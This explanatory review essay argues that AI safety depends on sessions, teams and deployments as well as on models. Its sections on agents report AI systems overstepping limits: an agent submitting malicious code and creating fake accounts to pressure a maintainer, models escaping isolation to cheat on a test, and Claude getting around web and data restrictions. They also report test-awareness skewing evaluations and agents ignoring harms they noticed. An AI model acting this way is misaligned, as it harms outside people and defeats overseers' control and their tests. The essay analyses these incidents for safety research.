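*Technological folie à deux* (2025), named after the psychiatric term for a delusion that two people share and reinforce, proposed a loop of this kind. In 300 simulated conversations with GPT-4o-mini, paranoia on each side increased paranoia on the other. The users were simulated too, so this doesn't show that people respond the same way. An experiment with people, reported in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), provides some evidence for the third step. A short chat with a sycophantic model made people more confident in whatever they were already leaning towards, while a chat with an ordinary model, if anything, made them less confident.

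Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, looked for the whole loop in 390,447 messages from the chat logs of 19 people who had experienced delusions while using chatbots. A language model labelled 15% of the users' messages and 29% of the chatbots' as endorsing a delusion. The researchers then estimated how much a delusional message raised the odds of later ones, and how quickly the effect faded.

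| Influence | Messages until half the effect has faded | Average effect on the odds of a delusional message | Share of messages where it raised the odds more than sevenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| User on chatbot | 0.5 | 1.3 times | 3% |
| Chatbot on user | 0.8 | 1.5 times | 1% |
| User on own later messages | 2.4 | 1.5 times | 3% |
| Chatbot on own later messages | 2.5 | 3.0 times | 26% |

Slow fading matters because the effects add up. If a chatbot endorses a delusion in every reply and each endorsement loses half its effect every 2.5 replies, the total levels off at about four times the effect of one endorsement. If the effect halves every half a reply, the total levels off at about 1.3 times. In these conversations, users tended to cause brief jumps, while the chatbots' consistency with their own earlier replies kept the delusion going.

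This is evidence of prediction, which is weaker than evidence of cause. In a conversation that stays on one subject, each message would resemble the last even if neither side influenced the other. Mehta and colleagues note that people have long built delusions around radio and television, which did not necessarily cause the delusions. Their participants had also volunteered for a study of chatbot harms, so the results cannot show how common such loops are. The same problem affects *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026), which collected 185 reports. The chatbot validated the person's beliefs in 59 reports and challenged them in 3, but someone whom a chatbot had talked out of a delusion would have had little reason to file a report.

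### The Character.AI case

In February 2024 a 14-year-old boy in Florida died by suicide after months of conversation with a character on Character.AI, a service on which people talk to invented personas. His mother sued the company that October, alleging that its product had made him dependent and contributed to his death. The company said it was heartbroken and offered the family its condolences. It also announced new safety features, including a pop-up that directs users who mention self-harm to a crisis line. It contested the lawsuit, and the parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no trial has established what part the chatbot played. (A later section covers lawsuits by US states against OpenAI.)

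Jiao and colleagues, who worked from press coverage, attribute the case mainly to over-reliance or misleadingly human-like design. They also list the lack of any step directing the boy to crisis help. They argue that tests of single outputs cannot detect such cases, because no single message has to cross a safety threshold. This argument is convincing for an attachment that grows over months, but less so for the missing crisis help, since a tester can check with one message whether a chatbot responds to a mention of self-harm.

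### Safeguards in long conversations

A chatbot's responses may become less safe over a long conversation. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) acknowledged that in long interactions "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". In its example, ChatGPT correctly points to a crisis line when someone first mentions suicide, but after many messages gives an answer that breaks OpenAI's rules.

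In December 2025 Anthropic published results from three kinds of tests of how its Claude models handle conversations about suicide and self-harm. The table gives the share of appropriate responses.

| Test | Opus 4.1 (older) | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One message with a clear risk | 97.2% | 98.7% | 98.6% |
| A conversation of several turns | 56% | 78% | 86% |
| Taking over a real conversation that an older model began | 36% | 73% | 91% |

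The rows use different cases and standards, so length alone doesn't explain the lower scores for conversations. But the last row shows a difference of 55 percentage points between Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.5, while anyone who saw only the first row would think that Opus 4.1 was nearly as safe.

That row measures whether a model can recover after a conversation has drifted. Recovery was much rarer in a similar test for sycophancy, where Opus 4.5 recovered in 10% of conversations and the smaller Haiku 4.5 in 37%. Anthropic attributes the difference to a trade-off with warmth, since it had trained Haiku to push back more, which testers sometimes found excessive.

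Long conversations would be riskier even if safeguards never weakened. If a model responds well to 98.6% of risky messages and its failures are independent, it has about a 49% chance of responding well to 50 in a row (0.986 to the power of 50). The failures probably aren't independent, because the model tends to stay consistent with its earlier replies. They would then be concentrated in fewer conversations, with more failures in each.

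Developers have since worked on the problem. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports that safe responses in the company's tests of long conversations improved by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. It does not give the starting rates, so a 50% improvement could mean a rise from 40% to 60% or from 60% to 90%. OpenAI also introduced short notes that carry serious warning signs from one conversation to the next.

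### Changes in users over weeks

A user can also change over time while the model behaves the same way every day. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-week experiment with 1,364 Americans. The researchers randomly assigned them to discuss personal matters every other day with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to a group without a chatbot. The chatbot had no memory of earlier conversations.

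In a three-week study, people who used a sycophantic chatbot felt increasingly understood by it. By the end, they were nearly as inclined to ask it for advice as to ask close friends and family. They rated their satisfaction with their real social lives at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for people who used a neutral chatbot, though they spent no less time with others. The differences were small and self-reported, and the study was short, but researchers could not have found them by testing only the chatbot's replies.

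In a separate part of the research, 500 people tried all three chatbots, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one, mostly because it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. A company that lets users' choices guide its design could therefore make its product more sycophantic without intending to.

Other experiments have found weaker evidence. In a three-week study in *LLMs as Oracles* (2026), people with a sycophantic model turned to it more and more for answers to subjective personal questions, while the rise among those with a balanced model was not statistically significant. But a direct comparison found no significant difference between the two trends (p = 0.99), so the study does not show that sycophancy caused the rise. *How a Chatbot's Response Style Shapes a Classroom* also describes a four-week randomised study in which the type of chatbot had no significant effect.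 People who chose to use the chatbot more were lonelier and more dependent on it, but this may be because lonely people use chatbots more.

### When nobody is responsible for the whole

Several agents working together can also produce a result that none would have produced alone. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams running on the same model. In one task, the agents had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient.

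No one could both catch 27 of the 28 sepsis cases among the 100 test patients and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient, so the agents had to decide how much safety to give up. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. Catching 27 cases would therefore cost at least $1,445 per patient on average, while an average of $1,000 would pay for treating only 14 patients, at best half of the sepsis cases.

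In each team, a manager agent divided the work into eight parts and gave each to a different coding agent. The researchers ran each setup, team or single agent, about 30 times with each of five Claude models. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model, the teams' programs missed about 16 more of the 28 sepsis patients than the single agents' programs did, a gap of 59 percentage points. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and 4.7, but only 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6.

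More capable models did not always have larger gaps. In a second task, the agents built a news recommender that had to avoid misinformation while attracting views. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap on this task, at 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. A company could not have predicted how its team of agents would behave from tests of a single agent, or even from tests of the same team on another task.

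Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of people in a group to leave a problem to somebody else. Agents in teams were less likely to run the finished program on real data, so they often didn't discover that it missed patients. Those that did were more likely to ignore the problem, explain it away or leave it to another agent. Developers usually want agents to keep to their assigned tasks, but here no agent had been assigned the safety of the whole program.

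The next table pools the results from the five models. The last column shows how much of each improvement disappears once the researchers account for whether any agent tested the program, noticed the harm and tried to fix it.

| Arrangement | Extra sepsis cases caught, compared with an ordinary team | Share linked to testing, noticing and fixing |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24 points | 84% |
| Team with a group chat | 13 points (could be chance) | 74% |
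| Team with a safety lead | 26 points | 76% |
| Team with a safety document | 15 points | 6% |
| Team with both lead and document | 32 points | 62% |

The safety lead was a coding agent responsible for the whole program and allowed to change any part of it. The manager wrote the document before dividing the work, and it seems to have made the agents more cautious within their own parts. Combining the two was the most reliable remedy in both tasks, although on the recommender it only partly closed the gap for Opus 4.6.

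Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when the researchers told the reviewers to look for safety problems. Telling every coding agent that it was personally responsible for overall safety, which might be expected to counter diffusion of responsibility, did not reliably help either.

Researchers can run the same AI team many times with and without a safety lead, which they could not do with a company and its safety manager. This shows that the safety lead caused the improvement on these tasks. Why it helped is less certain, because the researchers only observed the testing and fixing. On the recommender, those behaviours accounted for 16% of the gap, and that could be chance.

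The researchers also assumed the single agent's choice was right. A team that missed half the sepsis cases might have been keeping to its budget, and a program that treated everybody would have scored 100% for safety. They chose both tasks because an earlier study by Shen, Zhu and colleagues had found gaps in them, so the results don't show how common such gaps are. On a third task, writing consulting proposals, the gap was clear with Opus 4.1 but smaller with most of the other models.

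### One agent for each user

Those agents had the same goals, whereas *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied agents that work for different people and draw on the same limited resource. It compared a single agent serving everybody with a team in which each person had their own agent and the agents could message each other. It tested five models on 77 scenarios in four settings, usually with 20 runs of each arrangement per scenario. The figures below are for Claude Opus 5, as a percentage of the best achievable result.

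| What people shared | One agent for everybody | One agent each |
|---|---|---|
| An overnight computing budget | 64% | 30% |
| A queue for adding code before a deadline | 92% | 81% |
| A clinic's full appointment calendar | 84.3% | 70.5% |

In the fourth setting, groups ordered food or booked tables and trips together, and one person in each group had a special request, such as eating early because of medication. The single agent met that request about twice as often as the teams did.

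The teams failed for different reasons. With the computing budget, many agents did nothing. As teams grew from 4 to 16 agents, the share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% to 10%. At the clinic, one agent often had all the facts about an urgent patient, but none of them made the appointment. With the group orders, another agent had nearly always sent the special request to the agent placing the order, but that agent received it before ordering in only 47% to 67% of cases.

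More communication did not always help. Opus 5's clinic agents did better when they could not message one another (81.0%, against 69.5% when they could), since they could still share information through the calendar and patient notes.

The remedies also depended on the setting:

- **Computing budget:** A lead agent that ranked jobs by value helped, and teams of 4 or 8 then did better than the single agent.
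- **Clinic:** Instructions to book urgent patients the same day and act on any information received raised Opus 5's result from 70.5% to 95.3%. (The single agent did not get these instructions and might have improved too.)
- **Group orders:** Allowing only a lead agent to place the order made almost no difference. Blocking the order until the agent had read its messages rescued 73% of Opus 5's failed runs, compared with 46% when the researchers simply ran them again.

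Giving everybody the same agent would avoid many of these problems, but people may not want this. A patient might want an agent that puts them first, and a company usually won't share its plans with a competitor's agent.

### Identical agents

Agents that run on the same model can also fail by making the same choice. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes 30 agents that started work on a game at the same time. Eighteen of them gave their copy of the code the same name. In another experiment, agents sharing a queue all tried to get their jobs through by asking repeatedly, up to 30 times a second. In one run, they made 2.4 million requests and had 117 jobs accepted. Asking often is reasonable for one agent, so a test of one agent would not have revealed the problem.

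Shared information doesn't solve this by itself. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) describes nine agents choosing between two services that can complete eight jobs in total. If all nine learn that one service is working and choose it, the other goes unused. If each agent instead chose at random, with an 81% chance of picking the first service, the group would do better, completing 7.29 jobs on average.

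A better model can help with some group problems. Anthropic tested groups of four agents on a decision where the facts they all knew favoured the wrong option. The decisive facts were split among them. A single agent given all the facts nearly always chose correctly. Groups running on Mythos 5 did so about 85% of the time, compared with 17% to 36% for groups running on the other models tested.

### Testing a session or a team

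The experiments with agents show that the same model can produce much better or worse results depending on how people arrange the work. They are weak evidence of how often deployed teams fail. The researchers built the conflicts into the tasks, no real patients or customers were involved, and a careful engineer might never use a team without a safety lead. Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude models, and an Anthropic programme supported both their study and *Worse Together*. Agents do fail outside the laboratory. Paliskara and colleagues cite a swarm that hijacked a public wiki, but this doesn't show that it failed for the same reasons as the agents in the experiments.

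A test of a whole session should measure how behaviour changes during it. A tester could send the same risky message at the start of a conversation, after 50 messages and after 500, and compare the replies. The test should also include conversations that have already gone wrong, to see whether the model recovers. *Lost in Delusion* (2026) uses simulated users whose distress rises in stages. Simulations are easy to repeat, but in the medical experiment by Bean and colleagues, simulated patients were a poor guide to real people. Mehta and colleagues suggest replaying real conversations or training simulators on them. Neither method can measure what happens to a user over several weeks, which requires real people and a comparison group.

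The basic way to measure a team of agents is to compare its result for everybody affected with that of a single agent on the same task. Averages can hide the worst runs, so Srinivasan and colleagues also reported the level that the worst tenth of runs fell below. Testers should also vary the number of agents, because a team of 4 may work well when a team of 16 does not. The records of each run can show whether anyone tested the finished product and whether agents read their messages before acting, which helps in choosing a remedy.

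These tests need many sessions or runs, because messages in the same conversation are not independent. Mehta and colleagues had 390,447 messages but only 19 people. If a tester runs 300 independent sessions and sees no harm, harm could still occur in as many as about 1 in 100 sessions. Running 300 sessions can also be expensive. Paliskara and colleagues estimate that running 74 of their scenarios once with a team of Opus 5 agents takes about 3.4 billion tokens, the word fragments that models process.

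## How much safety can be gained by improving the model itself?

Testing whole sessions and teams would matter much less if developers could build a model that was safe wherever people used it. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024) that building such a model is mostly impossible.

### The email and the link

The main example is phishing, in which a criminal sends an email to trick someone into opening a harmful link or attachment. The email might mention an urgent deadline and ask the reader to click a link, just as honest colleagues do every day. The danger is in the page behind the link, which the model doesn't have access to when it writes the email.

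Suppose, with invented numbers, that a million people ask a model for such an email, and that 1,000 of them are criminals whose requests read exactly like the rest. A model that refuses half of the requests stops 500 criminals and turns away 499,500 honest users. A more intelligent model could not do better, because nothing in the requests separates the two groups. An email scanner has information the model lacks, because it can check where the link leads. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want most defences against misuse to be outside the model, where attackers use its output.

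They make a similar argument about disinformation. Even a model that never wrote a false sentence could summarise true news stories for someone who then presented them misleadingly. They cite research in which true but misleading posts contributed 50 times as much to vaccine hesitancy as false ones.

Narayanan and Kapoor apply their claim mainly to misuse. They think it applies less strongly to accidents and biased outputs, and they say that studying the model makes sense when the problem is people relying on bad medical or legal advice. They also make exceptions for content that is harmful however it is used, such as sexual images of children, and for copyrighted text that a model has memorised.

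The essay originally listed sexual images made without the subject's consent as another exception. Narayanan and Kapoor removed it after a reader pointed out that the model can't know whether the subject has consented. They still think that refusing to make any nude images is a worthwhile trade-off for many developers, but that refusing to write any emails is not. The model lacks the context in both cases, but refusing all emails would prevent much more useful work.

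### O'Keefe's reply

In May 2024 Cullen O'Keefe replied in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* that it sometimes makes sense to put a safeguard in the model and sometimes in the wider system or the place of use. O'Keefe thought Narayanan and Kapoor had made several important points, but that blanket statements ruling out either approach were unhelpful.

The two sides are partly answering different questions. O'Keefe's point is like saying that a car maker can fit better brakes without knowing where each customer will drive. Narayanan and Kapoor's is closer to saying that nobody can predict how many people the car will injure without knowing where and how it is driven. The pair also say that training models to refuse harmful requests is not useless, so the remaining disagreement is about how often the model is the best place to intervene.

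One way to decide who should prevent a harm is the legal principle of the "least cost avoider", which Narayanan and Kapoor mention. It gives the responsibility to the party that can prevent the harm at the lowest cost. For phishing emails, that is probably the company that runs the mail server. For sexual images of children, it is often the developer of the image generator.

The principle favours the developer more often than the phishing example suggests, because a change to a model reaches everyone who uses it. Suppose a better model would cut a certain harm by 20% everywhere, while a local safeguard would cut it by 60% where installed, but only a quarter of the organisations using the model would install it. If the harm is spread evenly among the organisations, the safeguard prevents 15% of the total (0.6 × 0.25), less than the better model. The organisations that don't install the safeguard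 are also likely to include those with nobody responsible for safety.

### Incidents involving children

Real incidents seem at first to strongly support Narayanan and Kapoor. Jiao and colleagues attributed 196 of their 1,331 incidents involving children to the model's behaviour, and 1,076 to deployment or misuse. The largest category, with 398 incidents, was using a system in a way that broke the norms of its setting. For example, Snap put a chatbot into an app with many young users, and the chatbot discussed unsuitable topics with accounts registered to 13-year-olds.

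Two coders independently classified a sample of 150 incidents. Their agreement on the type of failure was 0.67, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Researchers usually want more than 0.80 before they draw firm conclusions. However, the coders disagreed most about categories within the same broad group, such as improper use and malicious use, so the group totals may be more reliable than this score indicates. Even if the coders had wrongly put 200 model failures into other groups, the model's share would rise only from 15% to 30%.

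The rule for choosing a cause is a bigger problem. When several things had gone wrong, the coders recorded the one closest to the harm. Because a person often acts last, this rule, like the one behind NHTSA's 94% figure, tends to favor human causes over product causes.

In 2023, students at a school in Almendralejo, Spain, used a commercial app to turn photographs of female classmates into fake nude images, which then spread through group chats. Jiao and colleagues classify this as malicious use and place none of the blame on the technology, but they propose restricting what the app will generate. The girls in the pictures had never used the app, so warnings or training for its users would have given them no control. An app that refused to make the images would have protected them.

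About a third of the incidents (447) involved the sexualisation or sexual exploitation of children. Better safeguards in image generators might have prevented many of these, whatever cause the coders assigned to them. Such safeguards work best when a company runs the model on its own computers, because anyone who downloads a model can try to remove them. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that openly available models add substantially to the risk of sexual images made without consent.

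Chatbot failures are also hard to assign to either the model or its deployment. Jiao and colleagues attribute 146 incidents to over-reliance or misleadingly human-like design, and count these as deployment failures. But training partly determines how readily a chatbot agrees with its user, as Anthropic found when it trained Haiku 4.5 to push back more.

Public reports bias the totals too. Jiao and colleagues drew on three databases that rely mostly on English-language news, legal and regulatory reports, which cover sudden and shocking events more than dependence that builds up in private. One popular product can also generate many reports. Researchers have to change the technology and count the injuries to find out how much harm a better model would prevent.

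### Driverless taxis

Driverless taxis come closest to such an experiment. By the end of June 2026, Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The table compares its crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas, regardless of who was at fault.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Reduction |
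|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |

Crashes that injured pedestrians were 93% less common.

The figures for human drivers come from police records and traffic data for the same counties. Waymo leaves out motorways and gives more weight to the areas where its taxis drive most. It also adjusts the human injury rate upward, because police never hear about 32% of injury crashes. Without that correction, Waymo's reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%.

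The 95% reduction in serious crashes is based on about 3 crashes, where 58 would be expected at human rates. With so few crashes, a rough calculation puts the true reduction between about 85% and 99%. Waymo also needs a police report to classify a crash as serious and marks the severity as unknown if it can't get one in time. If three more crashes turned out to be serious, the reduction would still be about 90%.

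Waymo does this analysis itself, but federal rules require it to report its crashes, and it publishes the data so that others can repeat the work. Hawkins (2026), in *Waymo hits 170 million miles while avoiding serious mayhem*, reports that some safety advocates still consider the data incomplete. Quartz (2026) reports the objection that the taxis travel only on city roads mapped in advance. Waymo acknowledges that its cities get little snow and that it cannot adjust for the time of day. The comparison also leaves out crashes in which nothing touched the taxi, just as police records leave out such crashes for human drivers. If a taxi stopped oddly and two other cars collided while avoiding it, that crash would not count.

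Deaths are too rare to compare reliably. The US has about 1.2 road deaths per 100 million miles driven, so we would expect about three deaths if human drivers had covered the same distance as Waymo.

The human average also includes drunk drivers and old cars. A sober, attentive person in a new car would be harder to beat, and Waymo says it lacks the mileage data to make that comparison. Even so, these problems would have to distort the results a great deal to account for a reduction this large.

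Waymo's record is evidence that replacing the driver can prevent most serious crashes, at least on the roads Waymo has chosen, and it is much more direct evidence than NHTSA's 94% figure.

That choice of roads is one reason the model shouldn't get all the credit. Waymo also fitted its cars with sensors, mapped the streets and hired staff to help the cars remotely. Uber's cars in Tempe also had sensors, software and a person who could take over, but the result was very different. Waymo's figures therefore measure a whole AI system in a carefully selected setting, even though most of the work was technical.

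The benefit also varied by city. Waymo had 90% fewer injury crashes than human drivers in San Francisco, but only 65% fewer in Los Angeles. This was mainly because human drivers crash much more often in San Francisco (6.71 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 2.49 in Los Angeles). Waymo's rate was 0.67 in San Francisco and 0.86 in Los Angeles.

Waymo's remaining crashes depend more on other road users. It had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, but only 48% fewer in which one vehicle hit another from behind. These rear-end crashes now make up about half of Waymo's injury crashes. Even a well-driven car can be hit from behind, so improving Waymo's software further may prevent fewer of these crashes than automatic braking in other cars would.

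### The power cut and the school buses

On 20 December 2025 a fire at an electricity substation cut power to about 130,000 customers in San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's taxis were supposed to treat a dead signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes sent remote staff a request to confirm that it was safe to go. The company said its taxis got through more than 7,000 dead signals that day. But so many requests arrived at once that a backlog built up, and stationary taxis blocked traffic until Waymo suspended the service.

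Asking staff for confirmation is a sensible precaution when one traffic signal fails. During the power cut, it became a common-cause failure, because taxis all over the city depended on the same staff at the same time. Waymo could reduce the problem by making the software more confident at dead signals, which it said it would do, or by having more staff available. Crash rates would not have revealed the problem in advance, because a taxi that stands still in a junction injures nobody directly, although it can delay an ambulance.

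The school-bus problem was more clearly a fault in the software. American drivers generally have to stop when a school bus stops with its red lights flashing, because children may be crossing. In the autumn of 2025, the Austin school district counted 19 cases of Waymo's taxis illegally passing a stopped bus. The district reported further violations after an earlier software update, and that December Waymo recalled the software on about 3,000 vehicles. No child was hurt, so these cases are also missing from the injury figures. Jiao and colleagues include a similar case in their collection.

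The district had asked Waymo to keep its taxis off the roads while children travelled to and from school, but the company did not agree. Improving the software is the better permanent remedy because it works at any hour and in every city. But changing the taxis' hours would have protected the children immediately, before the software worked.

### Agents that exceed their task

In the email example, the model writes one email and sees nothing else. An agent that ran a whole phishing campaign would choose the victims, build the page behind the link and collect their passwords, so it would have the context that Narayanan and Kapoor say is missing. Their argument therefore weakens as a model does more of the work itself, although a criminal could still hide the purpose by dividing the work among several accounts.

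In 2026 several agents also did harmful things that nobody had asked for. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, was giving agents a simulated computer network to break into. AISI's *Incident Report*, from August, explains that it tests models with internet access and with some safety filters off to find out what they can do. In July its security team discovered that some agents had acted against real people and organisations outside the test. AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) describes the most serious case, in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to press its maintainer to accept it. The attempt failed, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

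AISI reviewed 122 runs of the test and found 19 such actions in 10 of them, according to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026). Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. Mythos 5 took such actions in 9 of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

If the 43 runs were among the 122, as seems likely, the other models in the same setting acted this way in only 1 of about 79 runs. That is about 1%, compared with 21% for Mythos 5. The model's conduct therefore mattered a great deal, though some of the other models may have stayed within the test only because they were less capable.

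The setting mattered just as much. Without internet access, none of the agents could have reached a real person. AISI accepted that its "evaluation design choices and specific configurations enabled the behaviour" to some degree. It had also not told the models to avoid the internet, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). As in the Tempe crash, either a better-behaved model or a safer setting would probably have prevented what happened.

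A clearer instruction might not have been enough. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, repeated the test in simulations at AISI. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if the researchers asked it directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in other companies' models, though the problem was especially prominent in Mythos 5.

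The setting played a larger part in four earlier incidents at Anthropic. Anthropic reported in September that it had told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the tests connected. Claude therefore had good reason to think its targets were not real. All four tests came from the same outside partner. Anthropic searched its records for similar cases, using Claude to review 9.2 million of them, and found no others as serious.

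Problems also occurred during ordinary work. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes Claude submitting a sensitive form on a real website, running commands on a server through a software flaw, and getting around restrictions on data and on its web tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic considered these cases much less serious than the earlier ones and their impact minimal. But some happened while Anthropic's own staff were using Claude, so unusual tests cannot explain them all.

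Anthropic responded by cutting off live web access in its internal evaluations, as Southern (2026) reported in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. This is a strong safeguard for a test, but much less practical for a customer who wants an agent to book travel or update a website.

### Why outer safeguards may protect less

AISI had given its agents internet access, so they did not have to escape. OpenAI, by contrast, had isolated its models in a test environment. According to *Washington Can't Afford to Ignore AI's Warning Shot* (2026), by the American think tank CNAS, OpenAI disclosed in July that the models had got out and broken into another company's systems to cheat on a cybersecurity test. Nobody had directed them to do so.

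A simple calculation shows why this matters:

harmful actions = number of tasks × share of tasks with a harmful attempt × share of attempts that get past the safeguards

The table uses invented numbers.

| | Tasks with a harmful attempt | Attempts that get past the safeguards | Harmful actions per million tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker agent | 1 in 1,000 | 1% | 10 |
| More capable agent, same conduct | 1 in 1,000 | 50% | 500 |
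| More capable agent, better conduct | 1 in 50,000 | 50% | 10 |

The more capable agent does fifty times as much harm, even though it attempts harmful actions no more often. To offset this, either the developer has to make it attempt them one-fiftieth as often, or somebody has to make the safeguards as effective as they were before.

Safeguards can weaken in this way partly because a capable agent can try more routes around them. If each route independently has a 1% chance of working, an agent that tries 100 routes gets through 63% of the time (1 − 0.99^100). A capable agent may also find flaws that the designers did not know about, including one that defeats several safeguards at once.

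People are also likely to give a more capable agent longer tasks, more access and less supervision. AISI cites the growing use of models for long, unsupervised tasks as a reason to study the models' conduct in addition to its own test environments. Supervision may also become more difficult. Järviniemi and colleagues warn that a model that gives invalid reasons for its actions could be harder to monitor, because a supervisor may believe its claim that the target is simulated.

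This argument applies more to some safeguards than to others. An agent on a computer with no network connection can't send an email, however clever it is. Capable models can also help strengthen safeguards, for instance by finding flaws before an agent does. The argument is strongest where the agent needs broad access to be useful and only software rules or human attention limit what it does with that access.

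Safeguards inside the model can fail too. *Position* (2026), which argues for hard limits on what models can do, describes three places to put such limits: the training data, the trained model itself, and filters on inputs, outputs and actions. The first two act on the model. Each of the three fails in its own way, so the paper recommends combining them.

### Can developers improve a model's conduct?

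There is some evidence that improving the model itself can make it safer. Shen and colleagues mention earlier tests in which leading models took harmful actions in invented scenarios involving blackmail and corporate espionage. Anthropic has since reported substantial progress in reducing this behaviour in the blackmail tests.

But newer models do not always behave better. In UK AISI's simulations (*GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations*, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out attacks outside its task more often than the older GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5. A model that is more capable and makes more attempts would raise both shares in the calculation above. AISI ran these tests with the filters off, so they measure what the model attempts, not how much would get past the safeguards OpenAI adds to its products.

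It is also hard to tell whether a model has really improved. Anthropic's newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 in tests based on the AISI incident. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether this was due to better training or to the models being more aware of being tested. If awareness explains much of the difference, the models could behave worse in real work than in tests.

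Järviniemi and colleagues recommend counting bad behaviour as evidence against a model even when its reasoning suggests that it thought the situation was simulated. Good behaviour deserves less weight when a model suspects a test, because nobody yet knows whether it would behave the same way without that suspicion. Waymo can check its tests against records of 271 million miles of real driving, including how many people were hurt, but no developer has published a comparable record for agents.

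## How can a whole deployment be assessed, and who answers for it?

Waymo had to decide that its taxis were safe enough to drive alone before it had any record of them doing so. A hospital or shop considering an AI system is in the same position. It can test the model, but it also has to examine the people, the setting and how they affect each other.

### Three layers of testing

*Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023) divides safety testing into three layers. Capability tests examine the AI system and its parts. Human-interaction tests examine how people use the system and how it affects them. Systemic-impact tests examine the system's effects on institutions, the economy and the natural environment.

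The main example is misinformation. A capability test can measure how often a system produces false statements. Researchers need experiments with people to find out whether these statements mislead anyone, because that depends on who reads them and on details such as whether a label marks them as AI-generated. To find out whether the statements damage public knowledge, researchers have to study a whole society, because the damage depends on how people share news and whether trusted institutions check it.

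Weidinger and colleagues also mention a fake picture of an explosion at the Pentagon that spread on Twitter. Several news outlets reported the explosion as real, and the US stock market briefly fell. A capability test could have shown that an image generator can draw a convincing explosion, but not that editors would publish the picture without checking it or that investors would react.

The framework comes from Google DeepMind, which develops models. *Evaluating social and ethical risks from generative AI* (Weidinger and Isaac, 2023) gives model developers the main responsibility for testing capabilities. It assigns the evaluation of human interaction mainly to the companies that build applications, and of systemic impact mainly to governments and other outsiders. This division matches each group's expertise, but it is also convenient for a model developer. It works less well for a company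 like OpenAI, which both develops its models and runs the chatbot, and so holds records of how people use it.

The researchers also collected all the tests of generative AI's social and ethical risks that they knew of in October 2023. Of these, 85.6% assessed capability, 9.1% human interaction and 5.3% systemic impact. Each test counts equally regardless of the effort involved, so a long trial in clinics has the same weight as a list of questions.

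Nobody appears to have repeated that count, but more recent reviews suggest that developers and researchers still rely heavily on tests of the model. *How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* covers 210 safety benchmarks, of which 170 test only for risks their designers defined in advance. Only 72 state which risks they leave out, and only 36 distinguish more severe harms from less severe ones. Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, examined 186 reports that developers published with new models and 248 later sources. They found that developers reported little on social impacts, and less over time on bias and environmental impact, while outside researchers covered bias and harmful content more thoroughly.

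Neither review can show how much testing with people has grown, because benchmarks rarely involve users and Reuel and colleagues left out effects that depend on the deployment. Researchers have run good experiments with real users, for example on health chatbots and sycophancy, but these were research projects, not routine checks before a release. For agents, Bengio and colleagues report that systematic reliability tests are limited and follow no common standard, and that some faults, such as relying on outdated information, may appear only in real use.

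*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that test reports record the system version, the environment and the interaction. A hospital could then check whether a test resembled its own use of the system. The hospital would also have to allow for how common the danger is among its patients.

*The Missing Variable* (2025) proposes that the usual risk equation include a term for how well the people, technology and organisation work together. A single number might help a buyer compare two deployments, but it would not show what needs repair.

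### Upstream and downstream safety

Safety engineers have long assessed machines where they are used. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) call this "downstream" safety in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*. Their term "upstream" safety covers work on general-purpose models before anyone has chosen a use for them, such as testing whether a model will explain how to make a bomb or could escape human control.

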